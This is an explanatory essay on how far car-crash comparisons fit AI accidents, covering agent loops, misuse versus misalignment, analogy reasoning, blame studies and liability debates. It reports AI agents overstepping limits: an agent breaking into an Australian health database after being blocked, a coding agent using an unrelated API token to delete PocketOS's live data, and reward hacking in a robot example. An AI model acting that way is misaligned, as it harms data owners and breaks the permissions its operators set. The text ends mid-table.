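# What comparisons with car crashes get right and wrong about AI accidents

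## What counts as an accident, a tool and an AI agent

People often explain harm caused by an artificial intelligence (AI) system by comparing it to a car crash. The comparison is largely reasonable, because cars are useful and dangerous, people build and drive them, and most crashes are unintended. How well it fits depends on how the harm came about, which varies more among AI systems than among cars.

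A driver presses the brake pedal, a corroded brake line bursts, and the car hits the one in front. In another case, a person asks an AI system for statistics, a website blocks access to some of them, and the system uses a weakness in the site to enter a database that nobody gave it access to. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) describes a similar incident in Australia in mid-2026, involving a system made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Nobody wanted the crash or the break-in, but the break-in got the data, while the burst brake line did nothing to get the driver home.

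### The basic terms

An accident is harm that nobody intended, whatever its cause and whoever is to blame. A drunk driver who hits a cyclist has had an accident in this sense and may still go to prison for it. Both cases above are accidents.

A tool chooses no steps of its own, and its effect follows from how a person uses it. A hammer that hits a thumb, for example, does so because of how someone swung it. A system malfunctions when it departs from its intended function in a way that serves no objective it is pursuing. The burst brake line is clearly a malfunction, but the break-in is at best a doubtful one because it moved the task forward.

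An AI agent is an AI model that has a task, can act (for example, by running code, browsing or sending messages), and chooses its own steps. "Chooses" means only that the model's output determines the next action, rather than a line of code or a person's instruction. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses its steps without a person specifying or approving them. It doesn't imply consciousness or legal independence, and a court that finds a system highly autonomous can't tell from that alone who should pay for an accident.

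Every agent has a developer who makes the system, a deployer who puts it to work with particular permissions, and a user who gives it a task. One company can fill all three roles, as OpenAI apparently did in the Australian case. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) reports that the case occurred during internal training and evaluation.

### How an AI agent works

A typical agent is built around a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train the model on text. A training program gives it a passage, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and slightly adjusts the numbers to make the actual word more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including computer code and accounts of how people solve problems.

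Developers next train the model by reward, a method called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's numbers to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. Scores can come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers write or choose the scoring procedure, but they don't write the steps the model takes. If the score depends only on the result, training reinforces whatever steps led to a high score, including ones the developer would have forbidden if anyone had thought of them.

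To turn the trained model into an agent, the deployer places it inside a fairly simple piece of software that runs a loop:

1. The software gives the model the task and a description of the actions available.
2. The model produces text that specifies an action, for example a web address to open or a short program to run.
3. The software carries out the action and adds the result, which may be a page of data or an error message, to what the model reads next.
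4. The model produces another action in light of everything so far. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software reaches a limit on time or money.

Suppose an agent is asked to find figures on medicine spending, and its third action returns a message refusing access. The model might then tell the user that the data are unavailable, search for another source, or write a program that tries variations on the web address until one opens. The user's request doesn't determine which it does, and neither does any rule in the loop unless the deployer added one. The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation and the software usually draws from those probabilities, so the same agent can respond differently when given the same task again.

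With only three plausible actions at each step, a twenty-step task has about 3.5 billion possible routes, and real agents have far more than three options. A developer cannot check all of these routes in advance. The developer or deployer can still set limits at the point where the software carries out an action, by making it refuse certain kinds of action, stop and ask for approval, or keep a log for someone to read.

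### From a hammer to a general-purpose agent

Four familiar systems mark out a rough scale of autonomy.

| System | What a person settles | What the system selects | Where it operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Every blow | Nothing | Wherever somebody swings it |
| Cruise control | The speed, the steering, when to switch off | How far to open the throttle | A car with an attentive driver |
| Driverless car | The destination | Route, lane, speed and braking | Roads and conditions its designers have specified |
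| General-purpose AI agent | A task in ordinary language, and the permissions | The actions themselves, including new programs it writes | Often the open internet |

Unlike a hammer, cruise control uses feedback. It measures the car's speed and corrects it, uphill and down, without the driver touching the pedal. In a limited sense, it has a target. But an engineer wrote the whole rule and can calculate the throttle setting for any speed and slope, so if the car surges on a flat road, something has broken or the rule was wrong. Calling cruise control a tool stretches the definition slightly but harmlessly.

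A person no longer supervises a driverless car from moment to moment, and engineers no longer write the complete rule for how it behaves, because the software learns much of its behaviour from data. The car can still do little more than steer, accelerate and brake. Its designers also intend it to drive only within a limited set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions, called its operational design domain.

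A general-purpose agent has neither of those limits. A driverless car that meets a closed road can wait or go round, but an agent that is blocked online may be able to write a program to get past the block. It often works in an open environment, where nobody has listed or limited the contents and possible actions in advance. For car comparisons, the largest step on the scale is from the driverless car to the agent, so comparing agents with driverless cars doesn't avoid it.

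A system's place on the scale depends on its permissions as much as on the model inside it. The same model can answer questions in a chat window, propose commands for an engineer to approve one at a time, or run overnight with permission to execute anything. An agent can be both obedient and highly autonomous. For example, an agent told to find some figures may have no aim beyond finding them, but it still chooses how to do so. The scale doesn't measure danger, since a lorry without any electronics sits close to the hammer and can kill a dozen people.

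### Misuse, accident and misalignment

People who write about AI risk usually sort harms by cause. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, such as fraud. An accident is harm that nobody intended. Misalignment means that a system pursues outcomes its developers or users did not want. Misalignment began as a research term, but companies now use it in their own policies. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, sets out how the company will disclose cases of misalignment.

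People often confuse "accident" with "misalignment". Whether an event is an accident depends on what people intended, while whether it is a case of misalignment depends on what the system pursued. So the break-in was both an accident and a case of misalignment, the brake failure was only an accident, and a fraud that goes to plan is neither. An event can also be both misuse and an accident, as when a criminal sets an agent to blackmail an official and the agent also shuts down a hospital's phones, which the criminal never wanted.

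Published schemes differ on where accidents belong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists the main causes of AI risk as misuse, misalignment and systemic risk (harm that emerges as AI spreads through an economy or a political system). It treats accidents, competitive pressure and corporate indifference as factors that amplify all three. It acknowledges that risks don't always fit one category, citing an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in which many didn't. *TASRA* (2023) classifies risks by accountability, meaning whose actions lead to the risk, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a talk drawing on research he did at OpenAI, Ngo suggests dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. The accountability questions are probably the most useful of these for judging a single event,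 because each can be checked against the facts separately.

The accident framing owes much to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Public discussion at the time dwelt on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, and the paper was meant to bring the subject back to engineering. It defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real AI systems, and sorts them by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or the right one may be impractical to check often. The objective may also be fine but the learning process flawed, for instance because the training data is poor.

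The paper that made "accident" a standard word in AI safety uses a fictional office-cleaning robot for its examples. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. It is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own camera. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The robot also throws away a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper, tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket, and carries habits from the office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous. All of this can happen without any part of the robot breaking, so the paper was already using "accident" for events quite unlike a brake failure.

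Its vase example also shows why an open environment is difficult to design for. A designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but the room holds many other things it could damage, and nobody can list them all. A general rule against side effects is hard to write. One candidate penalises the distance d(s<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>0</sub>) between the room's present state, s<sub>i</sub>, and its starting state, s<sub>0</sub>. A robot trained on that penalty would also resist changes made by other people, since those increase the distance too. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. But the designer would then have to define "nothing", and a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box could cause harm.

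Amodei and colleagues expected three trends to make such accidents more pressing: reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and growing autonomy. They illustrated the third by contrasting systems that only make recommendations to people with systems that act directly and may cause harm that people cannot correct in time. The robot was a thought experiment and the paper gives no accident rates, but the three trends describe today's agents well.

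### The objection to the word "accident"

David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that the word "accident" excuses the people responsible. ("X-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final.) He expects companies to release AI systems negligently unless regulation stops them, as he would with any technology whose harms fall largely on outsiders. Calling the resulting harm an "accident" makes it sound unpredictable, although the people involved should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. He also objects to "misuse", because it suggests that a villain intended the harm. He thinks the reality is in between, with fairly ordinary people accepting some risk to everyone else in return for a large benefit to themselves. He calls most of this risk structural and likens it to climate change.

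The replies to Krueger's post came from people who share much of his worry. Rohin Shah pointed out that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes are "accidents" in ordinary speech and that people blame Boeing for them anyway. To him, "structural" is the word that suggests no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger granted that this was a good point. Steven Byrnes added that the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which investigated the 1979 nuclear plant failure in Pennsylvania, assigned plenty of blame in its report. Olivier Coutu, however, noted that road safety specialists are moving away from "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault, and another commenter observed that some car insurers write "collision" instead. Rob Bensinger doubted that "recklessness" would work better, because developers who didn't feel reckless would conclude that the risk was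 low.

Much of this dispute is about the connotations of "accident", which depend on who hears it. An aviation investigator takes the word as a reason to look for causes, while a motorist may take it as an excuse. Defining an accident as unintended harm, whoever is to blame, removes most of the problem in principle, and Krueger said he was mainly criticizing the either-or choice between accident and misuse.

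The definition does not answer one part of the objection. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he wrote in the discussion, and in the extreme case he is plainly right. A company that is certain its product will injure people and sells it anyway cannot excuse itself by saying it did not want the injuries. Most real decisions involve less certainty. Somebody knew of a chance of harm, or ought to have known, and went ahead, so the decision was deliberate even though the harm was unintended. In the Australian case, Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the model was an internal one without the safeguards of its public products, and somebody had to decide to run it that way. Calling such an event an accident is accurate, provided that there is still an inquiry into who decided what.

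### The checks, in order

Someone judging whether an AI accident is like a car crash can work through seven checks. The order matters because later checks depend on the answers to earlier ones.

1. Write the comparison out as an argument, including the premises that its author left unstated.
2. Trace the harm back to the decisions of particular people and organisations.
3. Find out whether the person nominally in charge could in practice have prevented it.
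4. Work out whether the system malfunctioned or was pursuing a goal by a route that nobody wanted.
5. Check whether the statistics and tests that work for cars would tell anyone much about this system.
6. Judge whether investigating the accident would show what to fix, and whether the fix would come in time.
7. Choose the legal comparison last, once the facts above are as clear as they are going to get.

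## Writing the comparison out as an argument

"Cars kill people too" is a premise without a conclusion. Someone who says it after an AI accident may mean that the company should pay, as a careless driver would, that the public should accept the harm, or that the law can stay as it is. To check the argument, someone has to write out its conclusion and the premises that seemed too obvious to mention.

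### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy starts from a familiar case, called the source, and draws a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the basic form. The source and target are alike in some known respects, the source has a further feature, and so the target plausibly has that feature too. The conclusion never follows with certainty. Here is one way to fill in the remark about cars:

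1. AI systems are like cars. Both are useful, people make and operate both, and both sometimes harm people whom nobody meant to hurt.
2. Societies are right to allow cars despite the harm.
3. So societies are right to allow AI systems despite the harm.

The first premise is true and most people accept the second, but the argument is still bad. Asbestos insulation was useful, people made and installed it, and it killed people whom nobody meant to hurt. Many countries have banned it. So the three shared features can't be what makes it right to allow cars.

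Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, offered a convenient way to find the missing part. In a 1966 book she set out source and target in two columns. Similarities run horizontally between the columns, and the connections that make one thing lead to another run vertically within each column. She required the vertical connections to be causal, and there had to be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause operates in the target. Suppose a garage skips an inspection, a corroded brake line bursts and the car crashes. The garage is to blame because the inspection would have found the corrosion. An AI company that skips a safety test before an accident is to blame on the same grounds only if the test would probably have revealed the behaviour that did the damage. The argument is no stronger if both firms were in a hurry or both machines were expensive.

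Her causal condition is slightly too strict, because a strong correlation can sometimes substitute for a known cause. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and in 1749 he predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too. His prediction was correct, although he knew of no cause linking the twelve features to this attraction. He still wanted someone to test it by experiment.

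The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in *Structure‐Mapping* (1983) that people drawing an analogy carry over relations between things rather than attributes of the things, and prefer relations that belong to a larger system, such as a chain of causes. Someone who compares an AI company with a carmaker is thinking that the carmaker controls the design and the design affects how many people die, not that cars have wheels.

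A neat match of this kind can still mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica is more like the cold Mars of today than the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, even though the earlier Mars was more likely to have had life because it was probably warmer.

The first comparison that comes to mind also isn't necessarily a good one. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) describes an experiment in which people had to build a persuasive analogy for a situation that paralleled the plot of a popular film they had seen. 70% of them used the film when it also resembled the situation on the surface, but only 30% used it when there was no surface resemblance. The driverless car may appeal as a comparison partly because it resembles an AI agent on the surface, since both run on trained software.

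Paul Bartha, a philosopher who has written at length on analogy, reduces the test to two conditions. In the source, the shared features must be clearly connected to the feature that the argument carries over. The target must also not differ in any critical way that would break this connection.

British case law illustrates this. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held a ginger-beer maker liable to a customer who fell ill from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The maker could foresee that carelessness would hurt someone, and the customer had no chance to examine the contents. A court later applied the same principle to engineers whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to apply it in the case of a workman injured by a defective crane, because he'd had a chance to examine the crane and knew about its defects. The courts went by whether the injured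 person had a chance to inspect, which was part of the reason the ginger-beer maker was liable, even though a crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is.

### Four conclusions that people draw from cars

The car comparison can support at least four conclusions: that people are to blame, that the risk is acceptable, that existing law is enough, and that safety will come with experience. To the extent that these conclusions are true of cars, each is true for a different reason.

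People are to blame for most car crashes because someone, whether the driver, the garage or the manufacturer, made a decision that raised the risk and could have decided otherwise. They needn't have foreseen the details. Someone who lends a car to a drunk friend is at fault even if they couldn't have predicted how the friend would crash. This reasoning applies quite easily to AI, because companies decide what to build, when to release it and what permissions to give it, and they can make those decisions carelessly even if no one could have predicted the system's exact steps.

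Whether the risk is acceptable depends on how large it is and who bears it. Governments know roughly how many people die per mile driven, a single crash rarely kills more than a handful of people, and most of the people at risk also benefit from roads. Showing that an AI agent is useful doesn't establish any of this. The Roots of Progress' *Four lenses on AI risks* starts from much the same premise as the remark about cars, that powerful technologies such as cars, planes and drugs bring both benefits and risks. But it also compares AI with buggy software, with financial systems that collapse suddenly and with agents who pursue their own interests. It recommends giving AI no more power, and no less scrutiny, than people would give a human.

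The history of cars, if anything, supports writing new law, which makes it an odd basis for the third conclusion, that existing law suffices. After a crash, the police can usually establish who was driving, an engineer can examine the wreck, and an insurer can pay. Much of this works because legislators wrote rules specifically for cars, including driving licences, registration plates, compulsory insurance and vehicle standards.

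Cars became safer with experience, but this depended on crashes being frequent, limited in size and similar enough for one fix to prevent many more. An AI developer may replace a model before anyone has learned much from its accidents. A bad enough accident might also leave no chance to apply the lesson.

In the Australian case, the decision to run a model without the usual safeguards supports the first conclusion but is no evidence for the other three. Conversely, a spam filter that occasionally loses an invitation may pose an acceptable risk even if nobody was careless. In debate, people easily treat the conclusions as one, because "we live with cars, and we know whom to sue" sounds like a single thought, even though the second half is not an argument for the first half.

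### What other comparisons imply

A car with a driver is only one possible source. The table sets out six comparisons in their ordinary form.

| AI system as | Where the cause lies | Who answers for the harm | Remedy that suggests itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand tool | The user's purpose or skill | The user, or the maker if the tool was defective | Punish misuse, train users |
| Car with a driver | Usually a driver's error, sometimes a defect | The driver, then the manufacturer | Licences, insurance, traffic rules, recalls |
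| Driverless car | The driving software and the conditions it meets | The company that makes or runs it | Testing, permits, limits on where it drives |
| Industrial plant | Equipment, procedures and management acting together | The operating company | Inspection, backup systems, accident investigation |
| Animal | The animal's own behaviour and poor containment | The owner or keeper | Fences, leads, bans on dangerous kinds |
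| Employee | A decision made on the job | The employer, and perhaps the employee | Supervision, narrower authority, dismissal |

The same accident can fit several rows. Suppose again that a person asks an agent for statistics and it breaks into a database. If the agent is like a hand tool, the user is responsible for the break-in, but if it is like an employee who exceeded his authority, the employer is responsible for not supervising him better. It is a mistake to choose a row because it leads to a welcome remedy, since the remedy is supposed to follow from the comparison.

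In *AI is Like…*, a 2023 literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and noted what each brings to policymakers' attention. He grouped them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for or what side effects it has. "Tool" draws attention to reliability and engineering, for example, while "agent" draws it to incentives and the difficulty of getting a representative to act in one's interests. "Product" suggests that product safety law is enough, though such law can miss risks that arise during development. The Australian incident, for example, happened during development.

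According to Maas, analogies affect policy in five ways. They influence which inventions attract engineers and money, which academic fields study the results, which problems reach the political agenda, which remedies lawmakers consider, and how courts read the law. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to other weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals in combat, and these comparisons have very different consequences for whether the weapons are legal. In copyright suits over image generators, the plaintiffs called the systems "collage tools". Others replied that the systems are more like an art inspector who measures every picture, which would make training them lawful.

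Maas's historical cases are less conclusive about cause and effect. The American military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, and later set up US Cyber Command. Maas thinks the description contributed to that decision, and it may have, but the military presumably had other reasons too.

He also writes that an analogy can't strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is fair for a bare comparison such as "AI is like a car", but an argument that draws a conclusion from the comparison can fail outright if a premise about the target is false.

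### The hand tool

Of the six comparisons, the one with a hand tool puts the most responsibility on users and the least on makers. The usual argument is that a tool is neutral. A hammer can be used to build a house or break a window, and its maker can't control which, so only the person holding it is responsible. Applied to AI, this argument means governments should punish people who do harm with AI systems and leave developers alone.

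Because nobody can blame a hammer, the comparison has a real advantage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* summarises a paper on radiology in which Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch similarly argue that calling a system an "assistant" or an "ally" lets responsibility shift away from the people who should keep it, while "tool" leaves it with the radiologist. This is persuasive when the radiologist looks at the scan, considers the system's suggestion and signs the report.

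But the claim that only the user matters is too strong even for hammers. If the head flies off a new hammer, the maker is probably at fault. A maker's design choices also affect how many people are hurt, even if the maker doesn't decide who they are and the product is neutral between good and bad purposes. For example, a company that sells nail guns without a safety catch can expect more injuries.

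The tool comparison has a more serious problem when it is applied to AI agents. It is fair to hold the hammer's user responsible because the user controls every blow. The comparison also works well for someone who asks a chatbot for a fraudulent email, edits it and sends it, because that person chose both the purpose and the means. But the person who asked for statistics chose only the task, and the system selected the break-in. This is a critical difference in Bartha's sense, so the comparison doesn't support the conclusion that the user alone is responsible. People are still to blame, as the comparison implies, but the right person to blame may be the developer, who trained the model, or the deployer, who gave it access to the internet.

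A defender could reply that an agent is just a complicated tool, and that a user who sets it running and leaves is like someone who starts a chainsaw and walks away. This is sometimes fair, since a user who knows that an agent tends to work around access blocks and still lets it act without restrictions has been careless. But the complaint depends on what the user knew and could have done, and the developer usually knows far more about how the system behaves. A defender who argues this way has therefore given up the claim that only the user matters, and needs evidence about what each party knew and could control.

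### Experiments on wording and blame

Ordinary people seem to draw the same distinction. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 people in Britain and the United States a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants on average rated the user's blame at 86.7 out of 100 and the AI's at 47.4. When the user had asked only for money and the system chose to hack, they rated the user's blame at 49.7 and the AI's at 73.7. Measured in standard deviations of the differences between each participant's two ratings, the first gap is large (0.96) and the second is moderate (0.48).

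A further study with about 160 people added a developer who had skipped security tests. Participants judged that the developer had caused the losses about as much as the AI had. Ratings of the user fell, but those of the AI hardly changed. So people can blame the machine without excusing its developer, which is some evidence against the fear that talk of AI "agents" shields companies from blame.

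These experiments changed what happened in the story. Changing only the wording has had much weaker effects. The most thorough test is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which had 815 participants in the United States. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plainer wording. For instance, one version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions on topics including responsibility for harm, loss of control and safety testing. The results favoured little or no effect of wording on twelve of the thirteen measures and were inconclusive on the other.

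The other 97 participants read articles warning of catastrophe, which let the researchers check whether a single reading could shift opinion at all. Reading them lowered confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37, meaning the data were about 37 times as probable if opinions had changed as if they hadn't. Even these readers barely changed their ranking of how responsible users and developers are for harm.

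Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, report more of an effect, but their evidence is weak. They told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", a system whose dangerous advice put people in hospital. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure, and in the other, the company's system generated it. The AI's average responsibility rating was 49.9 out of 100 in the first version and 49.1 in the second. The company's was 72.1 and 69.3, a small difference in the opposite direction to the prediction. Effects appeared only in statistical models that included the students' experience with AI. In those models, less experienced students held the AI more responsible when the wording presented it as an agent (p = 0.032), and the same wording reduced the company's responsibility, mainly among more experienced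 students. The sample is small, so both results need repeating before anyone relies on them.

Starker descriptions may have more effect. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, an experiment with about 320 people, found that participants gave an AI system more responsibility for a work of art when the story presented it as a humanlike artist rather than an artist's tool. However, credit for a picture is quite different from blame for an accident. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) found no overall difference in trust between human-like and plain product descriptions among 954 people. But *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) found that the metaphor used for an AI agent influenced what users expected of it and how they later evaluated it.

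The best evidence on behaviour comes from the workplace. *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which 1,261 managers reviewed documents containing deliberate errors. The documents were identical except for a label attributing them to an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. Across the whole sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on the main outcomes.

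Among the 23% of managers whose firms already listed AI agents on an organisational chart, the "AI employee" label did make a difference. Managers who saw it caught 7 percentage points fewer errors than those who saw the "AI tool" label, and asked for further review 22 points more often. They also assigned 9 points less accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. These firms were larger and keener on AI than the rest, so it is hard to tell whether the chart itself made the label matter. The consulting firm BCG, where three of the researchers work, doesn't mention this subgroup in its summary of *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026). It describes the article as finding 18% fewer errors caught in a study of more than 1,200 managers.

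The nearest evidence on policy preferences is about crime. In a 2011 study that Maas describes, people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order measures, while people who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on public-health measures. A majority of both groups still preferred law and order. Stone (2026) adds in *Narrative Frames* that researchers define "frame" inconsistently, which makes it risky to assume that an effect found in one study holds in another. None of these experiments presented AI as a car or measured support for AI regulation, so claims that the car comparison lulls the public into accepting AI, or turns people against it, are guesses.

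## Tracing the harm to human decisions

The conclusion about blame is the easiest to defend of the four that people draw from cars, although its best recent defence compares AI with telephones. In *We don't need to panic about AI*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) contrasts the alarm over the break-in at the Australian health website with the reaction to outages at Telstra and Optus, which left many Australians unable to reach the emergency number. People blamed the telephone companies for those outages, not the companies' computers.

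People did once blame computers. Quiggin recalls that "the computer made a mistake" was a routine excuse in the 1960s, until the public learned that the fault usually lay in bad information or a badly written program. He wants people to make the same adjustment for AI agents. Written out, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a computer system fails, somebody who programmed it, ran it or fed it information made a mistake.
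2. An AI agent is a computer system.
3. So when an agent does harm, either the person who typed the prompt or the company that produced the program made a mistake.
4. Whoever made the mistake should pay. If nobody can work out which of them it was, each should be liable for the whole loss.

Lawyers call the arrangement in the last step joint and several liability. If a break-in costs $1 million to put right, the victim can collect the full sum from either the company or its customer, and the two then argue about how to split it. This stops them from avoiding payment by blaming each other.

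It could be harsh on users, though. A student whose request for medicine statistics leads to a break-in has not been careless, yet would in principle owe the full amount whenever it was hard to tell who was at fault. Victims would usually pursue the company because it has more money, but users couldn't rely on that.

The third step also leaves out people such as the deployer who set the agent's permissions, who may be neither the prompter nor the producer. One reader commented under Quiggin's article that whoever left the data exposed shared the blame. Everyone may also have taken reasonable care, in which case a rule based on mistakes gives the victim no compensation. These are reasons to consider more people who might be responsible, but none is a reason to hold the software responsible.

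### Ferguson's hammer and Higgins's "rogue" agents

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, made a similar case on 25 September 2026. An interviewer at a Reuters event in Austin had asked how he would apply the agency's existing powers to the Australian break-in. According to Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026), he said he would keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools", meaning the idea that they break loose and have their own desires. He said "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences.

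Ferguson also claimed that in many cases where companies announced that a system had escaped their control, the audit trails show that somebody had instructed it. An audit trail is a log of what a system was told and what it did. He likened this to an internet joke in which a man tells his computer to hack a website and is horrified when it does.

Some cases may well fit. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, about the investigation the FTC has since opened, reports that Ferguson thinks developers should be liable when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that end in hacks. He is probably referring to the intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

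The Australian case fits this argument badly. *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had given its systems a fairly mundane data collection task, and that they turned to hacking when they struggled to get the data. On that account, nobody typed anything like "hack that website". Ferguson could correctly reply that the agents were still carrying out an instruction, but that is true of every accident in which an agent had a task. We can tell from the instruction who started the agent, but not whether that person chose the harmful step.

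Ferguson's record suggests a more careful view than the hammer comparison does. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. According to Brinsa's summary of the dissent in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), Ferguson thought that a provider of a product with lawful uses is at fault only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break the law with it. So he considers what each party knew and controlled. The demand to hold companies to account also comes from the other side of politics. Lina Khan, the previous FTC chair, wants regulators to enforce existing law against AI firms, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026).

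In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) objects to the word "rogue", which he takes to mean that an agent independently decided to do something prohibited. He sees no sign of that in the OpenAI incidents. The agents' actions were unexpected, but he believes OpenAI had not restricted them, so calling the agents rogue excuses the company for failing to set limits.

Higgins is right that the word can divert blame, but he claims more than his evidence supports. To show that there were no restrictions, he cites a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a review of the agents' internet use, but Altman doesn't say there what limits were in place. Higgins also infers that OpenAI probably wanted to see whether the agents would hack, since it could easily have told them not to, but a company may fail to forbid something because nobody thought of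 it.

### How blame for car crashes spread beyond the driver

When someone is hurt with a hammer, the obvious culprit is the person using it, and at first sight the driver is just as obviously to blame for a car crash. For much of the twentieth century, Americans treated road safety mainly as a matter of driver behaviour. Campaigns urged people to drive carefully, the police fined those who didn't, and according to a popular joke, the most dangerous part of a car was "the nut behind the wheel".

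A few researchers had already started asking why some people live through violent impacts. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived an aircraft collision as a trainee pilot in the First World War, spent years studying the question. He concluded that much depends on what the body hits and how quickly it stops, which meant that an engineer could save lives without preventing any crashes.

Ralph Nader brought this idea to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). The book opens with the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear suspension Nader blamed for drivers losing control. A later chapter describes the "second collision", in which occupants hit the interior of the car just after the car hits something else. Rigid steering columns could impale drivers, and dashboards had hard edges. Designers' decisions could therefore determine whether anyone died in a crash, even when a driver's mistake caused it.

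General Motors, which made the Corvair, hired private detectives to look into Nader's life, and its president apologised at a Senate hearing in March 1966. That September, President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set safety standards for new cars and obliged manufacturers to tell owners about defects. The first standards required seat belts and steering columns that collapse on impact. A companion law, the Highway Safety Act, pressed states to improve road design, licensing and driver training. Engineers fitted crash barriers and lamp posts that break away when a car hits them.

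The Corvair, Nader's most famous example, may also have been his weakest. A 1972 federal study found that the early Corvair was no more likely to go out of control than comparable cars. But neither the argument about the second collision nor the case for the law depended on the Corvair.

People still tend to blame the driver. A US government survey of crashes between 2005 and 2007 assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in 94% of them. The survey defined the critical reason as the last event in the chain leading to the crash, and the agency that ran it warned against reading it as a finding of fault. Even so, people often quote the figure as proof that drivers cause nearly all crashes. In an accident with an AI agent, the last event is usually something the agent did, so blaming the agent on that basis alone would repeat the mistake.

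Someone who compares an AI accident with a car crash isn't necessarily blaming the user. The user is roughly like the driver, and the developer is roughly like the carmaker. The owners of the websites and databases that an agent uses are a little like road authorities, since they decide on the safeguards that limit the damage from a mistake, as crash barriers do on a road.

### The PocketOS deletion

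On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave a first-hand account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an employee of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two companies had reason to blame each other, so the points they agree on are probably reliable.

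The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing, when it ran into a problem with login details. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program give commands to an online service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses. The agent used it to delete a Railway storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data and the backups that PocketOS could see. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

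On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The only backup they had to work from was three months old. The permanent damage was much smaller than he feared. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway recovered the data on Sunday, within half an hour of its chief executive getting involved.

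To trace an accident like this one, an investigator can list the decisions made by the developer, the deployer, the user and anyone else whose system was involved, then ask whether changing each one would have prevented the loss. PocketOS was both deployer and user, and Anthropic and Cursor shared the developer's role.

| Who | What they decided | Would a different decision have prevented the loss? |
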